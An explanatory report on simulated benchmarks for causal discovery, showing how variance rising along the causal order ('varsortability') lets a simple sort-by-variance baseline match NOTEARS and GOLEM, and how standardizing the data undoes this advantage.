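# Varsortability and scale artifacts in simulated causal-graph benchmarks

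## Simulated causal graphs and the methods tested on them, 2014 to 2020

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to infer which variables cause which others, usually without experiments. A discovery method takes a table of measurements and returns a graph, with one node per variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Real data rarely come with the correct graph, so researchers test these methods mostly on data they simulate from graphs they construct. In 2021 three researchers showed that in the usual simulations variance tends to increase from cause to effect, a property they named varsortability, and that a method can score well just by ordering variables by increasing variance. Researchers have since disputed how much of the reported progress depends on patterns like this one and whether real data share them. A related question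 applies to the artificial data that researchers use to test tools for interpreting neural networks.

### Graphs, causal orders and equivalence classes

The graphs are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which no path of arrows returns to its start. A variable's parents are its direct causes. Its ancestors are all the variables with a path of arrows leading to it, and its descendants are all the variables that a path from it reaches. A causal order is any ordering of the variables that puts every cause before its effects. Every DAG has at least one causal order, and many have several, because two variables with no path of arrows between them can appear in either order.

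Most benchmark work assumes a linear additive noise model. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus a noise term of its own, independent of all the other noise terms:

X_j = Σ_k w_kj X_k + N_j, or for all d variables at once, X = WᵀX + N.

The entry w_kj of the matrix W is the strength of the direct effect of variable k on variable j, and it is zero if no arrow runs from k to j. Learning the graph means finding which entries of W are nonzero.

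The number of candidate graphs is enormous. With 20 variables there are about 2.3 × 10⁷² DAGs, a count that Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, give to explain why nobody can try them all. A worse difficulty is that different graphs can produce identical data. Take a chain A → B → C. Here A and C are correlated, but among cases that share the same value of B, A carries no further information about C. Reverse both arrows, or make B a common cause of A and C, and the pattern stays the same. A collider, A → B ← C, leaves a different one: A and C are unrelated overall but become related among cases with the same B. (If either of two unconnected faults can stop an engine, then among stopped engines, ruling out one fault makes the other more likely.)

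A Markov equivalence class is a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The chain shares its class with two other graphs, while the collider is the only graph in its class. When the model is linear and the noise Gaussian, the covariances contain all the data's information about the graph, and every graph in a class can generate the same covariances. So without a further assumption, no amount of data can identify which graph in a class generated it.

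Two long-standing methods identify a graph only up to its equivalence class, so some edges in the graphs they return have no direction. The PC algorithm tests for conditional independence and removes the edge between any two variables it finds conditionally independent. Greedy equivalence search (GES) and its faster version, called FGES or FGS, move step by step through equivalence classes to improve a penalized likelihood.

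Even this much requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Peters and Bühlmann constructed an example where it fails: X₁ = N₁, X₂ = −X₁ + N₂, X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + N₃. The direct effect of X₁ on X₃ and the effect through X₂ cancel, so X₁ and X₃ are independent. PC and GES returned the wrong graph, the collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃, in all 100 simulated data sets.

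### Why the tests run on simulated data

Scoring a method requires knowing the correct answer, and few sources provide it. Randomized trials are expensive, slow and often unethical, while expert judgement is scarce and partly subjective. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe these obstacles at length and argue that the field needs better synthetic experiments rather than fewer.

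The most common real data set, which Karen Sachs and co-workers published in 2005, contains measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in human immune cells. It includes a consensus network that biologists accept based on experiments, but the network used as the correct answer varies between papers. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, used 7,466 samples and a network of 20 edges, whereas Ng, Ghassami and Zhang (2020), in *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs*, used 853 samples and a network of 17 edges.

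The shortage has eased only a little. A systematic review, *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), found that the field still relied on synthetic data and a narrow range of real datasets. *CausalArena* (2026) describes synthetic models as the dominant tool for evaluation at scale, but also lists newer testbeds, including a large collection of river measurements and physical devices that allow controlled interventions.

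A simulation contains only the mechanisms its maker thought to include, and the maker is often testing their own method. *Composable Causality* (2026) adds that these mechanisms tend to resemble whatever model form is current when someone writes the generator. For most of 2014 to 2020, that form was the linear additive noise model.

### The usual recipe

The recipe has five steps.

1. Draw an undirected graph at random. In an Erdős–Rényi (ER) graph every possible edge appears independently with the same probability. In a scale-free (SF) graph nodes join one at a time and attach preferentially to nodes that already have many edges, which produces a few highly connected hubs. The label ER-2 means an expected two edges per node, SF-4 four edges per node.
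2. Orient it. A simple way is to shuffle the variables and point every edge from the earlier variable to the later one, which rules out cycles.
3. Give each arrow a weight, drawn uniformly from the two intervals −2 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 2. The gap around zero keeps every effect large enough to find.
4. Choose the noise distribution and, for each variable, its scale.
5. Sample. Draw the noise terms, compute each variable from its parents in causal order, and repeat, typically 1,000 times.

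The researcher then runs the competing methods on the samples alone, compares their output with the hidden graph, and averages the results over about ten newly generated graphs. Three papers relevant to the rest of this report used close variants of this procedure.

| | Equal-variance theorem (2012) | NOTEARS (2018) | GOLEM (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Random order, each edge with fixed probability | ER-1, ER-2, ER-4, SF-4 | ER-1, ER-2, ER-4, SF-4 |
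| Size of weights | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Noise | Gaussian, variance 1 for every variable | Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel, same scale for every variable | The same three, plus Gaussian with standard deviations between 1 and 2 |
| Variables | 5, 20, 40 | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100, and up to 3,200 in a test of speed |
| Samples | 100, 500, 1,000 | 20, 1,000 | Mostly 1,000 |

Nobody sets the variances of the variables themselves in this recipe. They follow from the graph, the weights and the noise.

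### Two ways to count mistakes

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges to add, remove or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. Suppose X₁ causes X₂, and both cause each of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. One method recovers all seven arrows but adds a false one, Y₁ → Y₂. Another method's only error is to reverse X₁ → X₂. Both learned graphs have an SHD of 1.

One of the two mistakes is much worse than the other for someone who wants to predict the result of an intervention. Peters and Bühlmann (2013) used this example to motivate a different count in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*. The structural intervention distance (SID) is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph leads to a wrong prediction of how the second variable responds when someone sets the first. The calculation assumes that the analyst estimates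 each effect by adjusting for the first variable's parents in the learned graph.

Under this procedure, the extra arrow only makes the analyst adjust for one irrelevant variable, so the SID is 0. The reversed arrow makes the estimated effect wrong for eight of the 20 pairs. The effects of X₂ on the three Ys are wrong because the analyst no longer adjusts for X₁, which influences both X₂ and the Ys. The effects of X₁ on the Ys are wrong because adjusting for X₂ removes the part of each effect that passes through X₂. The other two errors are the effects of X₁ and X₂ on each other.

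The SID is 0 whenever the learned graph contains every true arrow, no matter how many false ones it also has. A graph with every arrow that a correct causal order allows therefore gets a perfect SID but can have a very high SHD. SID mostly measures whether a method found the causal order, and SHD whether it found the individual arrows. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) makes this point in choosing to report both. SID is also not a mathematical distance, because it changes when the two graphs swap roles. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that averaging the two directions still violates the triangle inequality.

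Conventions for SHD also differ. The 2012 equal-variance paper counts a reversed edge as two mistakes, while the NOTEARS paper counts it as one. The GOLEM paper divides the total by the number of nodes, so SHD figures from different papers cannot be compared directly.

### Assumptions that identify the whole graph

Identifying a single graph within the equivalence class requires an assumption about the noise or the form of the effects. One option is to assume that the noise is non-Gaussian. If B = wA + N and N is non-Gaussian, regressing A on B leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with B but still depends on it, and that dependence shows that A causes B. Shohei Shimizu and co-workers proved in 2006 that non-Gaussian noise makes the full graph of a linear model identifiable. DirectLiNGAM (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) uses the same principle to find a causal order in a small fixed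 number of steps. Nonlinear effects with additive noise also make the graph identifiable, except in some special cases.

Another option keeps the model linear and Gaussian but requires all noise terms to have the same variance. Peters and Bühlmann's 2012 paper, published in a journal in 2014, proves that the distribution then determines the graph. Their proof supposes that two different graphs generate the same distribution. Two variables, L and Y, must then have the same other parents in both graphs but be joined by an arrow that points in opposite directions. With the values of those shared parents fixed, the remaining variance of L is the noise variance σ² in the graph where the arrow leaves L. In the other graph, L also receives a contribution from Y, so its remaining variance is larger than σ², which contradicts the assumption that the two distributions are the same.

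The assumption greatly improves accuracy when it holds. In dense graphs of 20 variables with 1,000 samples, a greedy search built on it had an average SHD of 8.2, against 57.6 for PC and 69.1 for GES. Such graphs have 57 edges on average, so an empty graph would have done about as well as PC. But on sparse graphs with 40 variables and only 100 samples, PC did better than the greedy search.

The two authors also tested the method on data with unequal noise variances. They drew the variances of ten variables from an interval around 1 and widened it in steps, until it ran from 0.1 to 1.9. With an interval of 0.6 to 1.4, the unrestricted GES solution scored better than the equal-variance one in a comparison of model fit in 93% of cases, so the violation could usually be detected from the data. The graphs estimated under the equal-variance assumption still stayed fairly accurate as the interval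 widened, and were never less accurate than those from PC.

Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, also in a journal in 2014, removed the Gaussian requirement. They score a graph by how badly each variable's parents predict it, with each squared error divided by that variable's noise variance:

score(W) = Σ_j (1/σ_j²) · E[(X_j − Σ_k w_kj X_k)²].

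When the squared error is weighted using the correct noise variances, or any common multiple of them, the true W is its unique minimizer among all acyclic matrices. If the noise variances are equal, unweighted squared error is enough to identify W, whatever the noise distribution.

A two-variable example shows how squared error can identify the direction of an edge. Let A cause B with weight 1.5, and let both noise variances be 1. Then A has variance 1 and B has variance 1.5² + 1 = 3.25. The graph A → B leaves 1 unit of variance unexplained in each variable, a total of 2. The graph B → A leaves 3.25 in B and 0.31 in A, a total of 3.56. The correct graph has the lower squared error, and Ng and colleagues prove that this holds for any nonzero weight when the noise variances are equal.

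If A is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100, but the causal relationship stays the same. The correct graph now leaves 100 + 1 = 101 of the variance unexplained and the reversed graph leaves 3.25 + 30.77 = 34.02, so minimizing squared error selects the wrong graph. The same mistake can happen without a change of units. In an example from Loh and Bühlmann, A has noise variance 1 and B = −A/2 plus noise of variance 1/4. The squared error is 1.25 for the true direction and 1 for the false one. Dividing each variable's squared error by its noise variance corrects the ranking, giving 2 for the true direction and 2.5 for the false one, but this requires knowing the noise variances.

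These results therefore differ in whether they depend on the data's units. Independence tests do not, and neither does the non-Gaussian theorem, because rescaling a variable does not change the shape of its distribution. (The first LiNGAM algorithm was sensitive to rescaling in practice, which was one motive for DirectLiNGAM.) The equal-variance theorem and the weighted score do depend on units, because both need the ratios of the noise variances in the data's units. Peters and Bühlmann note that the right rescaling turns any linear Gaussian model into an equal-variance model, but that finding it requires the unknown noise variances. They thought equal variances natural for variables from a similar domain. The assumption seems hard to justify for a table that mixes, say, incomes, ages and blood pressures.

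### NOTEARS and GOLEM

Until 2018 most methods searched through graphs one edge or one ordering at a time. Zheng and colleagues replaced that search with a smooth optimization problem over the entries of W. Their method, NOTEARS, minimizes

(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁ subject to h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where X now stands for the whole table of n samples. The leading term is plain squared error, as in the two-variable example. The penalty λ‖W‖₁ adds up the absolute weights and pushes small ones towards zero.

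The new idea was the constraint, h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0. W∘W is W with every entry squared, so none of its entries are negative. Each diagonal entry of its k-th power sums the products of squared weights along all routes of k arrows from a node back to itself. The matrix exponential adds up these powers, each divided by k!, and the trace sums the diagonal. The zeroth power is the identity matrix, which contributes d to the trace. The remaining terms come from cycles and can't cancel because none are negative, so h(W) is zero if and only if the graph has no cycles. For two variables, with weight a in one direction and b in the other, h(W) = 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only when a or b is zero.

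Because h has a simple gradient, standard numerical solvers can handle the problem. NOTEARS solves a short series of unconstrained problems with a growing penalty on h, then deletes every edge whose weight is below 0.3 in absolute value. "DAGs with NO TEARS" reports that the whole method takes about 50 lines of Python. The method can get stuck in a local optimum, but on ten-variable graphs its scores were close to those of an exact solver. In one ER-2 case with 1,000 samples and no sparsity penalty, the true weights scored 4.99, the exact optimum 4.97 and the final NOTEARS graph 5.02. Since the solver came close to the optimum, whether it found the true graph depended on the score it was minimizing.

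GOLEM, from Ng and colleagues, replaces squared error with a Gaussian likelihood and turns the acyclicity constraint into a penalty, λ₂h(W), alongside the same sparsity penalty. It comes in two versions. Write R_j for the sum of squared prediction errors for variable j. The losses, before penalties, are

- equal variances (GOLEM-EV): (d/2) log(R₁ + … + R_d) − log|det(I − W)|
- unequal variances (GOLEM-NV): ½(log R₁ + … + log R_d) − log|det(I − W)|

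The determinant term is zero for any acyclic W. Among DAGs, GOLEM-EV therefore minimizes the logarithm of the NOTEARS squared error, so it ranks graphs in the same order and its ranking depends on units in the same way. GOLEM-NV depends on the product of the errors instead of their sum. In the example with weight 1.5, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for A → B and 3.25 × 0.31 = 1 for B → A. The two products are exactly equal before rounding, and they stay equal in any units. So the unequal-variance likelihood does not depend on the units of measurement, but it also cannot choose within an equivalence class. The sparsity penalty still depends on units because it acts on the raw weights.

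In practice, GOLEM-NV tended to reach poor local solutions. The researchers started it from the solution of GOLEM-EV, which they found helped dramatically. The search behind their unequal-variance results thus began from a graph chosen by an equal-variance method.

### The first benchmark results

In the NOTEARS experiments, FGS was very competitive on sparse ER-2 graphs but quickly fell behind on the denser SF-4 graphs, where NOTEARS had a large lead that grew with the number of variables. PC and LiNGAM did so much worse than either that the paper omits them from its comparisons. NOTEARS beat FGS under Gaussian, exponential and Gumbel noise, and Zheng and colleagues noted that it did so without knowing the noise type. Loh and Bühlmann's theorem explains this result, because every variable in these simulations had the same noise variance, and under that condition plain squared error has its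 minimum at the true graph for noise of any shape. The NOTEARS paper cites the theorem to support its loss but leaves the conditions for identifiability to the works it cites.

On graphs of 10 to 100 variables, the gradient-based methods consistently beat FGS, PC and DirectLiNGAM. The two GOLEM versions performed best in most settings, with the clearest lead on large graphs. GOLEM-EV handled 3,200 variables in 12.4 hours, while NOTEARS was too slow beyond 1,600.

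On the Sachs protein data, no method came close to the near-perfect recovery seen in the simulations. NOTEARS and FGS both had an SHD of 22 against the 20-edge network, worse than the 20 an empty graph would score. Against the 17-edge version, GOLEM-NV had an SHD of 14, NOTEARS 15 and GOLEM-EV 18, so the best method beat an empty graph by only three edges. These results cannot settle much, because the data set is small and its reference network is debatable.

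The results for Gaussian noise with unequal variances were puzzling. Ng and colleagues correctly labelled this case nonidentifiable, since in theory only the graph's equivalence class can be recovered. As expected, GOLEM-NV improved on GOLEM-EV in most of these settings, and it beat NOTEARS by a wide margin on denser graphs. Yet NOTEARS performed extremely well on the sparsest graphs, even though its loss is justified only for equal variances. A year later, Reisach and colleagues described the graphs that GOLEM and NOTEARS recovered across noise types as remarkably close to the truth. They agreed that this may seem surprising when the model is wrong and the optimization can get stuck.

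Partial explanations were available. In discussing the identifiable cases, the GOLEM paper suggests that the data may have left the direction of only a few edges undetermined. That would help GOLEM-NV, but it does not explain why a squared-error method succeeds when its equal-variance assumption is false. The violation was also moderate, because standard deviations between 1 and 2 give variances that differ by at most a factor of four. Loh and Bühlmann had shown that plain squared error tolerates some inequality, and Peters and Bühlmann's test with widening intervals had suggested the same. These explanations do not account for why squared error would be so tolerant in graphs of 100 variables.

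### A warning from a climate competition

Part of an answer was already in print when GOLEM appeared. Entrants in the Causality 4 Climate competition, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, had to find causal links in time series with the features of weather and climate data. Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues won, placing first in 18 of the 34 categories and a close second in 13 more. *Causal structure learning from time series* (2020) describes their four simple algorithms. Each regresses the present value of every variable on past values of all the variables, in most cases over many random resamples of the data, and ranks possible links by the absolute size of the coefficients.

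The winners found that their predictions became considerably less accurate when they ranked links by p-value or by the T-statistic used to compute it, which divides each coefficient by its estimated uncertainty. A statistician would more naturally use one of these rankings. The winners found that normalizing the data first also made their predictions considerably less accurate.

To find out why, they simulated a linear Gaussian model without time structure. The model had 50 variables, each possible arrow was present with probability 1/4, and the weights came from a standard normal distribution. They drew 200 samples and repeated the simulation 100 times. With equal noise variances, the variables' variances rose along the causal order, and ranking arrows by raw coefficients separated true arrows from absent ones better than ranking them by T-statistics. When they rescaled the model so that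 every variable had the same variance, the two rankings performed about equally. When they rescaled it so that variance fell along the causal order, T-statistics did better.

The algebra is consistent with this. Converting a coefficient for i → j into a T-statistic multiplies it by, among other factors, the square root of the ratio of i's residual variance to j's, where each variable is regressed on all the others. In this simulation, effects tend to have larger residual variances than their causes, so the ratio is usually below one for a true arrow, and the conversion shrinks scores that should be high.

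The rescaling experiment is good evidence about the simulation, because changing the pattern of variances made the advantage disappear and then reverse. It is less direct evidence about the climate data, where Weichwald and colleagues offer the same effect as a possible explanation. They do not recommend raw coefficients in general. They think the raw scale may carry useful information when variables share a natural scale, as sea-level pressure readings at several locations do, but they still call normalization a reasonable first step when the natural scale is unknown. The GOLEM experiments, which came out four months later, used raw simulated data, as the NOTEARS experiments had.

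## Sorting by variance matches the leading methods, 2021

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach and colleagues explained how the usual simulation recipe makes variances rise from cause to effect, and tested how well a method can do using only that pattern. Their baseline, which sorts the variables by variance and uses no other information about direction, scored about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM. They then removed the pattern by standardizing the data, shifting and rescaling each generated variable to mean zero and variance one. NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM did far worse on the standardized data.

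### The two-variable case

Suppose that A = N_A and B = wA + N_B, with w not zero and the two noise terms independent. The squared error of a two-variable graph is the variance of the variable at the tail of the arrow plus whatever variance remains in the other variable after regression. If ρ is the correlation between A and B, the regression removes a fraction ρ² of the variance, in either direction. The two errors are therefore

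error(A → B) = Var(A) + (1 − ρ²) Var(B)

error(B → A) = Var(B) + (1 − ρ²) Var(A)

and their difference is

error(A → B) − error(B → A) = ρ² [Var(A) − Var(B)].

The true direction has the lower squared error exactly when Var(A) is smaller than Var(B). The correlation affects the size of the difference in error but not its sign. Orienting a single edge by squared error therefore means pointing it from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one, regardless of which is the cause.

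Since Var(B) = w² Var(N_A) + Var(N_B), the condition Var(A) < Var(B) is the same as

(1 − w²) Var(N_A) < Var(N_B).

If the noise variances are equal, this holds for every nonzero w, in agreement with the equal-variance theorem. It also holds in many cases that the theorem does not cover. When the weight is at least 1 in absolute value, the left side is zero or negative, so the noise variances do not matter. With a weight of 0.8, the cause can have up to 2.8 times the noise variance of the effect before squared error selects the wrong direction. With a weight of ±0.5, the limit is 1.33 times. Loh and Bühlmann's counterexample works because it exceeds this limit, with a weight of −0.5 and a cause that has four times the noise variance of the effect.

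This partly explains the puzzling GOLEM experiments, in which NOTEARS did well on sparse graphs despite unequal noise variances. For an isolated pair of variables, minimizing squared error finds the correct causal direction whenever the effect has a higher variance than the cause. Equal noise variances are only one way to meet that condition.

### How variance accumulates

A variable's variance is its own noise variance plus a contribution from each of its ancestors. Each contribution is the ancestor's noise variance multiplied by the square of its total effect on the variable. The total effect is the product of the weights along each path from the ancestor to the variable, summed over all such paths.

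In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ where both weights are 1.5 and every noise variance is 1, X₁ has variance 1, X₂ has variance 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and X₃ has variance 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 = 8.31. The variance of X₃ includes 1 from its own noise, 2.25 from the noise of X₂, and 5.06 from the noise of X₁, which passes through both arrows.

In a larger graph, an ancestor's effects through different paths can partly cancel. Reisach and colleagues consider heavy cancellation unlikely when the weights are drawn independently, for much the same reason that exact violations of faithfulness are unlikely. Variables further downstream also collect noise from more ancestors, which increases their variance. With the usual weights, between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, each step along a chain multiplies the inherited variance by w², which averages 1.75, and then adds fresh noise.

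The paper gives two lower bounds on how often a single arrow A → B runs from lower to higher variance. Both assume that A and B have no common ancestor and that no other path leads from A to B.

- If |w| is greater than 1, B has the larger variance regardless of its noise and its other parents. A weight from the usual range exceeds 1 with probability 2/3, so the probability for any such pair is at least 2/3.
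- If A is also a root, meaning a variable without parents, its variance is only its noise variance. For noise standard deviations drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2, the probability is then above 0.93. The same calculation for the range in the GOLEM experiments, 1 to 2, gives about 0.96.

The bounds were loose. Reisach and colleagues also simulated 1,000 ER-2 graphs of 30 nodes for each of several weight ranges. The average variance rose quickly along the causal order even when all the weights were small. They concluded that this pattern is hard to avoid in large graphs.

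### Varsortability

Varsortability is the share of cause-to-effect paths along which variance rises from the first variable to the last. Let E^k stand for the set of pairs (i, j) for which at least one path of exactly k arrows leads from i to j. Then

v = [ Σ_k Σ_(i,j)∈E^k inc(Var(X_i), Var(X_j)) ] / [ Σ_k |E^k| ],

where k runs from 1 to d − 1, |E^k| is the number of pairs in E^k, and inc(a, b) is 1 if a < b, 1/2 if a = b and 0 if a > b. A value of 1 means that sorting by increasing variance gives a causal order. A value of 0 means that sorting by decreasing variance does, and 0.5 is chance level.

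Calling varsortability a "share of paths" is slightly imprecise. It counts a pair of variables once for each distinct path length, so two paths of equal length between the same variables count as one (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023, *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*). The 2021 paper illustrates the calculation with three variables, A, B and C, whose variances are 2, 1 and 3, and the arrows A → B, B → C and A → C. The pair (A, C) counts twice, once for the direct arrow and once for the path through B. Variance rises in three of the four cases and falls only from A to B, so v = 3/4.

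The chain with weights of 1.5 has three paths, and variance rises along all of them, so v = 1. Recording X₁ in a unit ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and raises its variance to 100, while the variances of X₂ and X₃ stay at 3.25 and 8.31. Variance then rises only along the path from X₂ to X₃, so v falls to 1/3. Standardizing all three variables makes every comparison a tie, so v = 1/2. The causal relationships are the same in all three versions of the data.

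| Version of the chain | Var(X₁) | Var(X₂) | Var(X₃) | Varsortability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 1 | 3.25 | 8.31 | 1 |
| X₁ in a unit ten times smaller | 100 | 3.25 | 8.31 | 1/3 |
| Standardized | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

A varsortability of 1 identifies the graph, given enough data, because sorting by variance gives a causal order and sparse regression can then find each variable's parents. This identifiability condition is related to earlier ones but distinct from them. In 2020 Gunwoong Park proved a more general theorem than the equal-variance one, based on how conditional variances change along the causal order. Reisach and colleagues constructed a chain that meets Park's conditions although its variances are 4, 6 and 5, and a three-variable graph that fails them although its variances rise from 4 to 7 to 10.5.

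All of these conditions depend on the scale of the data, and it is hard to tell from a data set whether its scale is right. Measuring all the variables in the same unit doesn't guarantee that it is. In the paper's example, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

### A baseline that sorts and regresses

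Reisach and colleagues wrote a baseline called sortnregress (renamed Var-SortnRegress in the 2023 paper) to find out how much of a benchmark a method could solve from variances alone. It takes about a dozen lines of Python and works as follows.

1. Compute the variance of each variable and sort the variables from lowest to highest.
2. Take the second variable in this order and regress it on the first. Then regress the third on the first two, and continue until every variable has been the target of a regression on all those before it.
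3. In each regression, first fit ordinary least squares, and multiply each predictor by the absolute value of its coefficient. Then fit a lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. The rescaling makes the penalty heavier for predictors that looked weak in the first fit. The Bayesian information criterion, which trades fit against the number of predictors, determines the strength of the penalty.
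4. Draw an arrow from every predictor with a nonzero coefficient to the target of its regression.

With plenty of data from the chain as simulated, sorting by variance gives the order X₁, X₂, X₃. Regressing X₂ on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1.5. Regressing X₃ on both earlier variables gives 1.5 for X₂ and zero for X₁, because X₁ affects X₃ only through X₂. The nonzero coefficients give the edges X₁ → X₂ and X₂ → X₃, which make up the true graph.

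With X₁ in the smaller unit, the order becomes X₂, X₃, X₁. The baseline still finds X₂ → X₃, but it regresses X₁ on the other two and draws X₂ → X₁. The learned graph has one reversed arrow (SHD 1). It gives the wrong intervention effect for three of the six ordered pairs (SID 3). Conditional independence tests could not reveal the error, because the learned graph is in the same Markov equivalence class as the true chain. Minimizing squared error produces the same mistake.

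On standardized data the variances are all equal, so sortnregress uses an effectively random order. Reisach and colleagues call this version randomregress. It is a useful baseline because it shows how well a method can score through regression alone, with no knowledge of causal order.

In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how the accuracy of sortnregress depends on varsortability. They sorted simulated ten-node ER-1 graphs into ten bins by varsortability, with ten graphs in each. Even with edge weights between 0.1 and 0.5, they had to discard many graphs with high varsortability before the lower bins were full. Accuracy improved roughly linearly with varsortability. Sortnregress did significantly worse than a random order below 0.33 and significantly better above 0.66, with no significant difference in between. At about 0.93 it recovered the graph almost perfectly.

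### Raw against standardized data

The main experiment closely followed the setups in the NOTEARS and GOLEM papers. It used ER-2, SF-2 and SF-4 graphs with 10, 30 and 50 nodes, edge weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and 1,000 samples per data set, with ten repetitions of each setting. The noise was Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel. In one Gaussian setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for every variable. In the other settings, the standard deviations were drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2, so noise variances could differ by a factor of up to 16, compared with four in the GOLEM paper.

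Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in every setting. In a separate count on 50-node graphs, it averaged 0.97 for ER-1, 0.99 for ER-2 and ER-4, and 1.00 for SF-4, with no graph below 0.94. Denser graphs had higher values.

Each method ran twice on every data set, once on the data as simulated and once after standardization. The comparison included NOTEARS, PC, FGES, DirectLiNGAM, both versions of GOLEM, and MSE-GDS, a simple greedy search the researchers wrote for the comparison. MSE-GDS starts with no edges and keeps adding the one that reduces squared error the most.

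| Method | What it relies on | Effect of standardizing |
|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | Squared error | From excellent to far worse |
| GOLEM-EV | Logarithm of squared error | From excellent to far worse |
| MSE-GDS | Squared error | From excellent to far worse |
| GOLEM-NV | Gaussian likelihood, unequal noise variances | Improved |
| sortnregress | Order of the variances | From competitive to the level of a random order |
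| PC, FGES, DirectLiNGAM | Criteria that do not depend on units | No dependence expected |

On raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM in both SHD and SID. Results were similar across graph types and noise distributions. The order of the variances is therefore enough to reach these scores, but this does not by itself show that NOTEARS and GOLEM also rely on that order.

Standardizing the data changes neither the correlations nor the shape of any distribution, so methods that work from those have the same information as before. A large drop in accuracy must therefore come from a dependence on scale. MSE-GDS uses no gradients and no smooth acyclicity constraint, yet it failed in the same way as NOTEARS. A squared-error score is therefore enough to produce the drop, even if the details of the optimizer also contribute.

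Standardizing also changes the size of the true weights. Because NOTEARS and GOLEM delete edges with small weights, the drop in performance could have come from true edges falling below the threshold after rescaling. The researchers repeated the comparison with thresholds that differed by orders of magnitude, and for SHD they also used the most favorable threshold for each result. The differences between raw and standardized data hardly changed.

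With Gaussian noise of unequal variance, theory guarantees only that the equivalence class can be identified, so a method could miss the exact graph and still recover all the structure the data identify. Reisach and colleagues therefore also compared equivalence classes instead of individual graphs, using ER-2 graphs with ten nodes. The continuous structure learners (gradient-based methods such as NOTEARS and GOLEM) did poorly on standardized data by this measure too, which means they missed structure that the data still identified.

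GOLEM-NV did better after standardization, even though its likelihood does not depend on units. Reisach and colleagues started it from an empty graph instead of the GOLEM-EV solution that Ng and colleagues had used. On standardized data, starting from the GOLEM-EV solution did not improve the results, and the method sometimes failed to converge. This suggests that this starting point had helped on raw data because GOLEM-EV had already extracted the causal order from the variances. Reisach and colleagues conjecture that the first steps of gradient descent explain the behaviour of both GOLEM versions.

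Standardizing the data does not remove every usable pattern. In a causal chain, the correlations between neighbours still tend to grow downstream, and the paper uses this to guess the direction of standardized chains correctly more often than chance. The experiment also does not establish how variances behave outside simulations. On the Sachs protein data, varsortability was only 0.57, and the clear split between raw and standardized results did not appear.

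### Nonlinear models

Variances also tend to rise when the effects are nonlinear, though less reliably. For 20-node graphs with four common types of nonlinear function, average varsortability ranged from 0.71 to 0.97. The lowest averages came from small neural networks with random weights, including one ER-2 graph with a varsortability of 0.46.

To test whether these levels are high enough to exploit, Reisach and colleagues used a cruder baseline than sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance and draws an arrow from each variable to every one with a higher variance, without any regression. SHD would be meaningless for such a full graph, but SID still measures whether the order is right. The data came from additive models with random smooth functions (samples from a Gaussian process) and noise variance 1. Each data set had 1,000 observations, and there were ten repetitions.

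| Graph type | Average varsortability | SID, sorted by variance | SID, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-1 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| ER-4 | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| SF-1 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| SF-4 | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

Sorting by variance removed between 60 and 91 percent of the errors of a random order. Papers on nonlinear methods had often used random graphs as their baseline, and variance sorting would have been a harder baseline to beat. The improvement from sorting compares well with some of the gains over random graphs that Sébastien Lachapelle and co-workers reported in 2019 for more elaborate methods, although the simulations were not identical. These experiments do not show whether the nonlinear methods depend on variance, because Reisach and colleagues did not run those methods on rescaled data.

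### An independent report on NOTEARS

*Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (Kaiser and Sipos, 2021) reported the same weakness soon after the first version of *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* came out. Kaiser and Sipos approached it as a practical matter of robustness, since a user who changes the units of a column expects the causal graph to stay the same.

They showed that NOTEARS depends on the scale of the data and performs worse after standardization, and they gave an example with only a few variables. The two-variable formula implies the same weakness. Recording a cause in a small enough unit gives it a larger variance than its effect, and squared error then favours an arrow from the effect to the cause.

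Kaiser and Sipos concluded that NOTEARS searches for a sparse graph that explains variance well, and that such a graph need not be causal. The title of the 2022 journal version adds "when Dealing with Dimensional Quantities", which limits the claim to variables measured in units and seems fairer. Their example refutes any general claim that NOTEARS finds causes, but one small case provides little evidence of how far benchmark scores depend on scale. Reisach and colleagues address that question with larger simulations.

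### The same pattern in benchmarks of 2026

Many researchers responded by standardizing their simulated data, including several listed in the 2023 paper by Reisach and colleagues. The underlying simulation method has changed less. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) again measured extremely high sortability by variance on raw data from Erdős–Rényi and scale-free graphs. Of the algorithms it compared, only DAGMA, a later continuous structure learner, performed noticeably differently on raw and standardized data, which the paper suggests is due to information in the variances.

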